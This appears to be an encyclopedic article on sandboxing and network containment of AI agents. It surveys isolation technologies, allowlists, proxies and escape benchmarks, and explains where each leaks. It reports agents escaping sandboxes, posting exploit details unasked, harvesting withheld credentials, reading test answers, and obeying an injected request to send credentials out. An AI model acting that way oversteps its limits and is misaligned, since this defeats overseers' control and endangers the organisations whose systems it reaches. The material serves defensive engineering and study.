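# Containment and Sandboxing of AI Systems with Network Access

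## What does it mean to contain an AI agent that can reach a network?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through many steps by itself. Containment is the set of technical limits on which files an agent can open, which machines it can contact, and which passwords and keys it can find. These limits do not depend on the agent's cooperation. A firewall rule blocks a connection whether the agent attempts it by mistake, because a user told it to, or because an attacker manipulated it.

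Computer scientists have worked on ways to run untrusted programs safely since the 1970s, and in the 2010s a few researchers asked how to "box" a hypothetical machine much more intelligent than its makers. Containment became a routine engineering task once companies began selling agents that write and run code. It drew news coverage in 2026, when models from several developers got into real organisations' computers during tests.

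A chatbot answers and stops, while an agent works in a loop. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting until the task is done or it needs a person's input. In its example, a business traveller gives Claude photographs of a pile of receipts. Claude reads the amount and vendor from each one and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding a cap, Claude might ask whether it may fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, and then try again. Agents are useful because they can take unplanned steps like this, but that also makes it hard to list beforehand everything an agent will need to reach.

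Agents need a network for most of this work. The model usually runs in its developer's data centre, so an agent on a laptop has to go online to do anything. A coding agent can do little without packages, the bundles of other people's software that programs depend on and that programmers download from public registries. It may also need to look up documentation. The systems a customer wants it to work on, such as the expense tool, the mailbox or the database, are mostly on other machines.

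Each of these connections can also carry data out, because an agent has to send a request to fetch a web page, and that request can contain data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide for users of its coding agent Codex, warns of stolen code and secrets, malware, material under restrictive licences, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Even a short allowlist (a list of the only destinations an agent's code may contact) can permit more than it seems to. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the company's engineers first thought of their allowlist as a filter on destinations. They later came to see each entry as a "capability grant", because permission to contact a site is permission to use every function the site offers. For example, the product cannot run unless the list includes Anthropic's own interface,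 which also accepts file uploads.

One way to contain an agent is to give it network access only while it needs it. OpenAI's documentation for the cloud version of Codex describes two phases: a setup phase, which can go online to install software the user specified, and an agent phase, which runs offline unless the user chooses otherwise. Secrets such as passwords are available only during setup. This suits tasks whose needs are known at the start, but an agent that later finds it needs another library cannot download it unless someone has already allowed network access during the agent phase.

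### The path of a request

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a broken program, and the repair needs a package that the machine lacks. The message goes first to the harness, the software that surrounds the model. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) defines it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and produces effects outside itself. (Anthropic sometimes uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails alone.)

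*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in OpenAI's product. The harness combines the developer's message with standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the sandbox, the restricted computing environment in which the agent's commands will run. It sends all this over the internet to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case a command to install the package. A language model only takes in and puts out text, so nothing changes on the developer's machine until the harness runs the command.

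The harness now runs the command inside the sandbox. The sandbox may be a container, which separates programs from one another but shares the core of its host's operating system, or a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The install command tries to open a connection. At the network boundary, the egress control, a rule enforced outside the agent, determines which outgoing connections may pass. Often a proxy enforces the rule. A proxy is a server that passes on the sandbox's requests and can check or refuse them. If the rule allows the connection, the request reaches the outside server, which sends back the package. The harness then adds the command's output to the text it sent before and calls the model again. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user.

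The request would have stopped one step earlier in the setup OpenAI had intended for its own research, as described in the technical report on its July 2026 incident. Each run got its own container, and engineers controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Packages came from a package mirror, an internal service that fetches and stores public software so that sandboxes don't need to contact public registries themselves. Some workloads could also read internet content through a web cache, under central rules. OpenAI said it allowed this access because some of the work needed packages or browsing.

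The harness's connection to the model is separate from the sandbox's connection to the outside world, so the agent can still work when engineers cut the sandbox off completely. However, not every tool call goes through the sandbox. As Bolin explains, Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, must enforce their own limits. Each tool can give the agent another way to reach the outside world, and restricting one does not restrict the others.

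Containment also depends on where the harness runs. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* observes that developers often put the harness in the same container as the files it works on, which leaves the code that the agent writes and runs next to the user's credentials. Anthropic's hosted service keeps the code and the credentials apart. OpenAI's developer documentation also recommends a credential broker, which adds the password or key to an approved request after the request has left the agent's environment, so the agent can use a service without holding the key to it.

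### What the limits guard against

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents into three groups by source. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do harm, either maliciously or by running a destructive command they do not understand. In model misbehaviour, the agent takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. External attacks come through the tools, files and network connections that the agent uses, and include prompt injection and ordinary hacking of the software around the model.

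Better models do not simply shrink the middle group, because although they make fewer mistakes than weaker models, which misread situations and make obvious errors, they are also, in Anthropic's experience, better at finding routes to a goal that nobody thought to forbid. The company has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, and look through a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

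The groups also overlap. In February 2026, during an internal Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that looked like routine instructions but included a request to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was an outsider to the agent, but the instruction came from the legitimate user, and the model's built-in defences rely largely on what the user seems to want. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have stopped the attack in all 25 runs.

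The main argument for containment over training is that training only changes what an agent tends to do, so it sometimes fails. The same is true of instructions and of classifiers, which are smaller models that screen what an agent reads or does. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, the success rate of prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 was about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Its automatic screening of risky commands in Claude Code stops about 83% of the agent's overeager actions. Human supervision can fail too. Users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and paid less attention to each as the requests piled up.

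Training still matters, because an agent has to be able to write to some files and contact some services, and inside those limits only its tendencies protect the user. Anthropic accounts for both training and containment by treating risk as the likelihood of a failure together with its blast radius, the most damage the agent could do with the access it has. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the blast radius has grown because people keep giving agents more access. A year before writing its account, Anthropic would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to bring down an internal service, but such access was routine by the time of writing.

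### Why tests run without safeguards

In ordinary use, containment is one of several safeguards, along with training, classifiers and human approval. Developers deliberately remove some of the others when they test a model's hacking ability. Released models have cyber safeguards, which are classifiers and refusals that block hacking. A test with the classifiers on would partly measure the classifiers. OpenAI reports that it runs cybersecurity evaluations without them to estimate a model's maximal capabilities and then design suitable protections before release. Anthropic calls this practice standard for cybersecurity evaluations.

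The tasks themselves add to the danger. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model is told to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Most of the usual safeguards are off, and the testers do not yet know how capable the model is, so most of the protection has to come from the environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that leaving out the safeguards is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

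Developers differ in which safeguards they remove for testing. The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. OpenAI's ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts (standing instructions) or automatic review used in its products. Anthropic believes that its release safeguards would have blocked what its models did. That offers some reassurance to users of the released products, but those safeguards were not in place to protect the organisations whose systems the tests reached.

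Whether to allow internet access during a test is a separate decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the company's own incidents, where a misconfiguration had left the connection open, with one at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, where testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The argument for allowing access is that it makes a test more realistic, but there is no agreement yet on how to weigh that realism against the risk. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of the question.

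### From confined programs to boxed AI

Computer scientist Butler Lampson named the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who runs somebody else's program, a "service", on confidential data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking access to files is not enough. The service could leave the data in storage that the owner can read later, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also vary how hard it works the computer, so that another program could read a message from changes in the system's speed. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, meaning a channel not intended for communication at all.

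Total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, would certainly work. Lampson dismissed it as "quite impractical", because programs need the operating system for almost everything. He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. The operating system cannot be confined, so it has to be trusted, and its designers have to find and block every possible channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. Where blocking a channel is too burdensome, he suggested limiting how much information can pass through it.

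The rule applies to a modern sandbox with little change. A package mirror is a program that confined agents call. If many sandboxes share a mirror that agents can both read and write, it is the kind of storage Lampson described. In 2026, agents in OpenAI's research environment left one another messages in their shared mirror. Lampson worried about secrets, and a few bits leaked through a bill can be enough to reveal one. But an agent's outgoing message can also be an action, such as a command to a machine elsewhere. For such actions, a slow covert channel is probably much less useful than an ordinary web connection that somebody forgot to close.

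Work on AI boxing began with a different worry, that the program might be smarter than the people containing it. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and found considerable challenges in controlling even this narrow design. Early writers on boxing worried most that a sufficiently persuasive machine might talk the person reading its answers into letting it out.

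In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) proposed containment as a tool for testing, so that researchers could study an AI system before they trusted it. They did not think it could make an unsafe AI safe in the long run. They considered a laboratory cluster of machines in one data centre, connected to each other but not to the internet. They explained that this isolation, called an air gap, would not be enough by itself because it would not stop the AI from falsifying its test results, tampering with the monitoring, or hiding copies of itself in the hardware.

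Several assumptions that Babcock and colleagues made in 2017 no longer hold for commercial agents. They started from an AI disconnected from the network, but agents now normally work with a connection. They expected only a very small number of people to interact directly with the AI, so that a laboratory could screen and train them; today anyone with a subscription can put an agent to work on their own files. They also assumed that researchers would control all the information the AI learns from, but an agent with a browser reads text published by strangers, some of it written to hijack the agent. Finally, they assumed that the AI would have its own drives to preserve itself and gain more resources. Anthropic's review of its three incidents in 2026 found no sign of a model pursuing its own goal; the models were trying to finish the tasks they had been given.

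Babcock and colleagues' account of incentives has aged better. They sorted containment by how much it burdens the user. Heavy containment, such as letting the AI answer only a handful of yes-or-no questions, might hold a superintelligent system, but any developer who adopted it would fall behind competitors. Medium containment adds a modest burden. Light containment is convenient enough that people will use it, and includes the virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes that companies now use for their agents. Babcock and colleagues thought light measures were unlikely to suffice against a superintelligence. Critical vulnerabilities had been found within the previous two years in every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they looked at. Anthropic's experience since then has been more encouraging, in that the standard products have held up across its deployments, but flaws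 have appeared in the software that its own engineers built around them.

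## How is an agent's code kept apart from the machine it runs on?

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, disks and devices. To open a file or a network connection, a program must send the kernel a request called a system call. Kernels have millions of lines of code and contain mistakes, some of which a program can exploit to take over the whole machine. The forms of isolation that developers use for agents differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, draws the main distinction between sandboxes that share the host's kernel and those that give the agent its own.

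The table follows the usual ranking from weakest to strongest, although a test in August 2026 cast doubt on its last step.

| Form of isolation | What the agent's code shares with the host | What an attacker must defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files the rules leave open | The rules, or the kernel |
| Container | The kernel | The container's configuration, or the kernel |
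| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel, behind a substitute | The substitute, then the real kernel |
| Lightweight virtual machine | The hardware, through a small hypervisor | The hypervisor |
| Full virtual machine | The hardware, through a large hypervisor with many simulated devices | Any exposed part of that hypervisor |

In every row, the user may also share folders, tools or services with the agent. Several of the failures below came through these shared resources rather than the kernel.

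### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox is a set of rules that the host's kernel enforces on one program and everything it starts. Macs have Seatbelt for this, and Linux has tools such as bubblewrap and Landlock. According to Prasakis, the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok Build don't give the agent its own kernel.

Such a sandbox has nothing to boot, and the agent can work directly on the user's files with the tools already installed. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox of this kind for Linux that aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. The paper argues that containers and virtual machines, designed for long-running services, carry too much overhead for a Python snippet that finishes in 50 milliseconds.

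The known weak point is the other software on the user's computer. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes ways past the limits of four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote a file that the sandbox's rules let it write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran that file or loaded it as configuration. Editors and build tools automatically read many of the files in a project folder, so permission to write there can amount to permission to run code on the host.

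Their other findings concern the rules themselves. One sandbox blocked only a list of known dangers, and the list was incomplete. Another tool approved a command because its name looked harmless, without checking what the command would do. Three products let the agent communicate with a background service that had more power than the agent. The vendors have fixed most of these flaws. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but downgraded them because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. Pillar Security, where the researchers work, sells software for this problem, but the vendors' fixes and advisories are good evidence that the flaws were real.

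### Containers

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, so that it seems to have a machine to itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes containers built with Docker, the best-known container software, as the most common sandbox for agents' code. The operator starts a fresh container from a stored image, runs the agent's code in it, and destroys it at the end of the session. If the container were kept and reused, one user's data or tampering could carry over to the next user.

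A container takes more machinery to start than a process sandbox, but it still runs on the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single flaw in that kernel can be enough for an escape. Even without a flaw, an operator can undo the isolation by giving the container privileges it does not need or by leaving the container software's controls where the container can reach them.

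The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford introduced SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models exploit both kinds of weakness (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). The model works in a container that runs inside a virtual machine, and it tries to read a flag, which is a file in the virtual machine but outside the container. A model that reads the flag has escaped the container, but the virtual machine still separates it from the computer that runs the test.

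The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness the researchers planted. Four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that starts and configures a container, and six the kernel. A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others checked the ratings. A level 1 task is an obvious misconfiguration that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes, while a level 5 task takes one to two hours and requires a deep understanding of the system. The model is told that it is in a container and that its goal is to get out, but not which weakness is present. Nobody is monitoring for intruders, so it does not need to be stealthy.

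In the first round, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt. The large models did well at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and no model solved any task at levels 4 or 5. Across all tasks, those two models succeeded about half the time, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

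These scores reflect persistence as well as skill. GPT-5.2 scored 27%, well below the older GPT-5, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out, often after writing that the task was impossible. The Claude models rarely stopped early. A low score from a model that stops early is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't escape the container.

Within two months the benchmark was nearly useless for ranking the best models. Marchand and colleagues added results for GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. It failed in 14 of its 90 attempts, and in all 14 it had crashed its own sandbox while attacking it. The newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the earlier budget, and the first round had already shown that success rises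 with the budget. Part of the improvement is therefore due to longer runs, but agents that work for hours in real use can have long runs too.

The researchers also made mistakes while building the benchmark. Models found four unintended routes to the flag, two of them through default login details left on the outer machine. Ordinary development teams, who don't specialize in container escape as these researchers do, probably leave such gaps more often.

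The benchmark doesn't measure how a well-maintained container would fare, because every weakness was planted and already public. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that every successful breakout in the first round used an already disclosed vulnerability. In a separate test, outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. According to the model's system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests, it found no new way out, though the testers expected higher token limits to improve its results in general.

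Careful configuration and quick patching therefore help a great deal, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre does not regard an ordinary container as a strong boundary on its own. It recommends at minimum a hypervisor, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges. Marchand and colleagues likewise advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

### gVisor, a substitute kernel

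gVisor keeps the container but places a second, simulated kernel between it and the host. This substitute is an ordinary program that answers the container's system calls itself and makes a smaller set of requests to the real kernel. An attacker first has to break the substitute, and then find a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that it still uses. That remaining connection is its weak point, since the container and the host still ultimately depend on one kernel.

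How much gVisor slows an agent depends on the agent's work. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that, for agents in a healthcare setting, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. The delay hardly mattered because those agents spent 500 to 3,000 milliseconds waiting for each answer from the model. A coding agent that compiles a large program makes far more system calls, so gVisor would slow it more. Some build tools also depend on fine details of the kernel's behaviour, which can cause compatibility problems under gVisor, as *Sandlock* points out.

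### Virtual machines

An agent that takes over a virtual machine's kernel, called the guest kernel, controls only the simulated computer. To reach the host, it still has to get past the hypervisor, the program that separates the two.

Lightweight virtual machines leave out most of what a real computer has. The best-known example is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services uses to run customers' code in two of its services. Kata Containers runs groups of containers inside similar virtual machines. The speed penalty has become modest, and E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, starts a Firecracker machine in under 200 milliseconds.

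Inconvenience is more of an obstacle on a developer's own computer. The developer has to install tools and log in to services again inside the sandbox, and find a way to pass files in and out. Developers who find this too awkward and go without a sandbox get no protection, however secure its design. In a small, informal survey of 80 people, recruited mostly through professional and university contacts, Prasakis found that fewer than 40% of those who used coding agents ran them in any kind of sandbox. Respondents' complaints included setup and file sharing.

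A full virtual machine simulates a complete computer, with a display, disks and network cards, and can run almost any software unchanged. It takes longer to boot and uses more memory. It also exposes more code to attack, because each simulated device is software on the host that processes whatever the guest sends it.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent escaped from an ordinary full virtual machine on a Linux computer. An engineer at the security company had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model for security work, and asked it to get out. The first attempt used a recently published flaw in the host's kernel and crashed the computer without a clean escape. After the engineer installed the available updates, the agent escaped through known flaws in the networking component, because the fixes for them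 had not reached that version of Linux. The engineer then rebuilt the virtual machine software from the newest source code. Over runs of about 12 hours, the agent found several unreported flaws and combined three of them with a known one to escape again.

The engineer made some of this easier by running an old version of Linux with some processor protections switched off. The last escape relied partly on a kernel flaw that newer versions had already fixed. But the other three flaws it used were new, so installing updates promptly would not alone have removed them.

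The same agent also attacked Firecracker. It crashed the host using known kernel flaws but did not escape, although the engineer thought it might have with more time. The evidence is limited to one computer and one model, but it fits Firecracker's design, which gives an attacker much less code to work with. A hypervisor's size may matter more than how completely it imitates a computer when the attacker is an agent that can search for new flaws by itself. The tests in which Mythos Preview found nothing new were only about four months old, so reassuring results can quickly become outdated.

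### The openings that users need

An agent is of little use without access to the user's work, and even a flawless hypervisor can't protect what is shared with the agent. Docker sells a sandbox that runs each agent in a lightweight virtual machine, and it publishes a fairly frank list of exceptions to that isolation.

The largest is the project folder. When the user shares it directly, the agent edits the same files that the user sees, including ones that the user's own tools will later run automatically. Cohen and colleagues found this weakness in process sandboxes, and a separate kernel does not remove it. Docker tells users to review changes before running anything, and warns that one class of these files does not show up in the usual comparison of old and new versions. The alternative is to give the agent a private copy of the project and leave the original read-only, which means bringing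 the finished work back afterward.

Several smaller openings connect the agent to the host or to other agents:

- Agents in different sandboxes can share a store of "skills", meaning reusable instructions and scripts. An agent with write access can change what another agent later follows. Docker's documentation describes the store in one place as read-only by default and in another as writable unless the user opts out.
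- If the user's computer runs a helper for SSH, a common way of logging in to other machines, the sandbox can ask that helper to sign login requests. The private keys never enter the sandbox, but the agent can still use them.
- Local tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol run on the host with the host's permissions.
- The default list of websites that the agent may contact includes broad entries that cover many services.

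### Three designs from Anthropic

Anthropic has built three agent products, which differ in how much the agent shares with the machine it runs on. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on a remote server, and the service discards the container after the session. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so the design mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers apart from one another. It also makes Claude less useful, because Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files unless the user hands them over.

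Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network, because Anthropic reasoned that developers could judge such requests. Within weeks, Anthropic saw approval fatigue. Users became less attentive to the requests over time, which led to their 93% approval rate.

Anthropic responded with a process sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. Most actions inside the sandbox need no approval, and the number of approval requests fell by 84%, though this figure doesn't measure whether the agent made fewer mistakes. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often when they see it going wrong. Anthropic later added automatic screening of commands, which wrongly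 blocks only about 0.4% of harmless ones. Because the screening also misses some risky commands, the company recommends it as an addition to a sandbox, not as a replacement.

This sandbox can still be bypassed because a program outside it controls whether each command runs inside it. A careless approval, or a hidden instruction that misleads the agent, can cause that program to run a command outside the sandbox.

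Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the clearest case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings could include commands, so a developer who only wanted to review a stranger's code could have run an attacker's program. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it acts on a project's settings. Neither a stronger kernel boundary around the agent's commands nor more attentive users would have helped, because the mistake was in Claude Code's own startup code.

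Claude Cowork, the third product, is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic runs it in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, using the hypervisors built into macOS and Windows. The user picks a folder to share, and passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic, Claude could see only the shared folder and a folder of its own settings on the host. The isolation also prevents their employer's security software from seeing inside the virtual machine.

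At first the harness, which runs the agent's control loop, was also inside the virtual machine. Claude worked as an ordinary user of the simulated computer, and no outside program had the authority to make an exception for it. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer the user and help find the fault.

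Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, since the virtual machine still limits which files and network connections are available to the code that Claude runs. That is reasonable for the code, but the change puts more trust in software on the host. Containment now depends on the loop sending every command to the virtual machine, which was previously the only place it could send one. Anthropic also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some of them needed to work with programs there. It treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install.

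In July 2026 the company Accomplish AI disclosed that an agent in Cowork's local version could reach everything that the logged-in Mac user could, which qualified Anthropic's account of what the virtual machine could access. Accomplish AI estimated that roughly 500,000 users were exposed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the virtual machine had a writable connection to the host's file system that only its administrator account was meant to use, and a flaw in the guest's kernel removed that restriction. The hypervisor did not fail, but the shared connection was much wider than the folder the user had chosen, and access to it was restricted only by the guest's kernel, which an attacker controls after a successful break-in.

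Linux's developers had fixed the kernel flaw in mid-June. Techzine reports that Anthropic classed the finding as "informative" and released no specific patch, though the newest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default. People who still ran it locally remained exposed, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. Moving to the cloud keeps this exploit from reaching the user's computer, but the agent's code then runs on somebody else's machines.

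*CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes another flaw. Before starting the virtual machine, some versions of Cowork checked that its disk image was present and had the right version label, but not that its contents were unaltered. An attacker who could already run programs on the Mac could change the image and stay in the virtual machine across sessions, with access to the folders the user had shared.

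### The Mythos Preview episode

The best-known sandbox escape of spring 2026 involved an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was using internally. According to the system card, Anthropic gave the model a secured computer that was supposed to reach only a few chosen services. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher in charge of the test. The model developed a multi-step exploit, gained broad internet access, and sent the message, which the researcher received as an unexpected email.

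Both the escape and the email were part of the assignment. The model then posted details of its exploit on several hard-to-find but public websites without being asked, apparently to demonstrate its success. This created a risk outside the test, because a real attacker could have used those details.

The escape was also limited. The model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, were on a separate system with stronger protection. The model did not show that it could reach them or any of Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic says that, for this reason, the episode does not demonstrate a full escape from containment.

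Other incidents in the system card are closer to everyday use, because nobody had asked the model to escape. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes searched the computer's records of running programs for passwords and keys. In several cases they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including ones for messaging services and for its code storage. Anthropic is fairly confident that the models were trying to finish their tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. It found no behaviour this severe in the final version.

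Anthropic's routine tests had not revealed the scale of the problem before the company began using these versions internally. The tests struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, which is where the incidents occurred. Even a strong sandbox boundary also cannot stop an agent from finding secrets kept in the same environment as its code, since the agent does not have to leave the sandbox to reach them.

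## How is an agent's network access limited, and where do the limits leak?

Secrets that an agent finds in its sandbox do little harm until the agent sends them somewhere or logs in with them, and it usually needs a network connection to do either. An operator can block all connections, allow only approved sites, check the agent's requests at a proxy, supply internal copies of software and web pages, or leave the network open and keep a log. Most deployments combine several of these.

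### No network

An offline agent can still read and edit a project, run its tests and analyse files the user supplies. Codex starts offline both in the cloud and on a developer's machine. On the developer's machine, it asks for approval before running a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

The limits are weakest where people make exceptions for things that fail. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can reach the network only through a proxy. Most database drivers cannot use one, so they fail even when the user has approved the database's address. Anthropic's documentation suggests running such a command outside the sandbox, where no file or network limits apply. Claude may also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier decides whether to allow the retry, or the command runs without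 a decision from either. Administrators can turn these retries off. They can also prevent Claude Code from starting when its sandbox is unavailable. By default, it runs without one.

The user's data can still leave their machine when the sandbox has no network access. Anthropic points out that isolation does not change what is sent to the model, so prompts and any files Claude reads still go to wherever the model runs.

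### Allowlists

Many tasks need only a few outside services, so one design blocks all outgoing traffic except to sites on an allowlist. The agent can still install packages, read documentation and use its owner's online tools. For the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI offers an empty list, a preset list of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need, or unrestricted access. OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take trial and error, which probably explains why many vendors offer presets.

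Preset allowlists tend to be broad. OpenAI's includes github.com, google.com and microsoft.com, and Docker's *Security model* lists a wildcard for Google's APIs among its broad entries. An allowlist can't distinguish between a site's users, and anyone can open an account on a site like GitHub, so permission to contact it also covers whatever strangers have posted there. Docker warns that agents could also use such a site to send data out.

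Operators can limit access to an allowed site by request type or by time. Codex can restrict requests to the types meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads, but the site still receives the address of every page the agent requests, and that address can contain data. In Claude Code's automatic mode, Claude lists the sites a command needs, and a classifier reviews the list together with the command. The approval expires when the command ends, so no forgotten entries remain, but this method depends on the classifier's accuracy. Manual approvals can allow more than the user expects. If a user approves a site and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for its web-reading tool, and the same rule lets shell commands connect to that site in later sessions.

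An allowlist can also leak because it contains names such as example.com, while connections go to numerical addresses. Whoever controls a name decides which address it leads to, so an approved name could lead to a machine on the operator's private network. Codex looks up each name before connecting and blocks those that lead to non-public addresses. OpenAI says this reduces the risk without eliminating it, because Codex does not tie the connection to the address it checked. Where an attacker might control the lookups, OpenAI recommends a second control at a lower layer of the network. Claude Code added a similar check in version 2.1.284. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an approved name led to.

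### What a proxy can check

An allowlist depends on the component that enforces it, usually a proxy outside the sandbox, and the agent must have no way around that proxy. On Linux, Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in a separate network namespace with no direct outside connection, so a program that ignores the proxy gets an error. For larger deployments, Anthropic describes a container with no network, which can communicate only with a proxy on the host. In the cloud, it suggests a private network whose firewall blocks everything except traffic to the proxy.

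Most web traffic is encrypted, so a standard proxy can identify the site a program asked for but can't read the data it passes on. It can't tell a package download from an upload of the user's files. It also can't verify that the program gave the site's real name, which allows domain fronting, a technique for hiding one site's traffic behind another site's name. Anthropic lists this as a known limitation of Claude Code's built-in proxy.

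To inspect the contents of encrypted requests, the proxy has to decrypt them and encrypt them again before sending them on. The sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate, and somebody has to manage those certificates. Decryption makes finer checks possible, but an operator who wants to block uploads to a particular service, for instance, still has to write that rule, and each new rule may contain mistakes. Claude Code's proxy has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic to insert credentials, but it adds no content filtering.

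### Package mirrors and cached pages

A package mirror, like the one in OpenAI's research environment, lets a sandbox install software by connecting to only one internal address. However, the mirror has to reach the internet to fetch packages, and it also takes requests from the sandboxes it is supposed to keep offline. In 2026, flaws in OpenAI's mirror gave agents a way out through it. A mirror also delivers whatever the public registries contain, so unless the operator screens the packages, a sandbox can get a malicious one from the mirror as easily as from the original source.

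A web cache does something similar for reading, by letting the agent search and open stored copies of web pages without contacting the sites themselves. OpenAI uses one in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people who handle sensitive data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that no live request leaves the company's network when ChatGPT browses in this mode. An attacker who owns a website therefore receives nothing, not even the address of the page that ChatGPT wanted. If an operator only limits an agent to read requests, the site still receives that address.

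According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, turning on the setting may make search results stale or missing, and it disables ChatGPT's agent mode, long research tasks and file downloads. OpenAI first offered it to organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. Codex, like Lockdown Mode, uses cached search by default, but Lockdown Mode does not change what Codex's commands can reach on the network.

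Caching stops data from leaving through the browser, but a cached page can still contain hostile instructions. Connected apps are another risk. In managed company workspaces, Lockdown Mode does not switch them all off, and administrators have to decide which to allow. OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of an action. Reading from a trusted app shows an attacker nothing, although it may bring sensitive data into the conversation. Writing to the app is riskier, especially if outsiders might see what the agent wrote.

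The protection also disappears if the cache fetches missing pages from the internet, because the agent's requests then cause live traffic again. In its plan after the July 2026 incident, OpenAI limited high-risk research workloads to a cached service. Other workloads need case-by-case approval to fetch live pages through the service.

### Open access with logging

A list of allowed sites cannot cover some work, such as research on an unfamiliar subject, because neither the agent nor its operator knows in advance which sites the agent will need. The remaining design leaves the network open and records what the agent does. Codex works this way if a user enables network access without also turning on the proxy that enforces destination rules.

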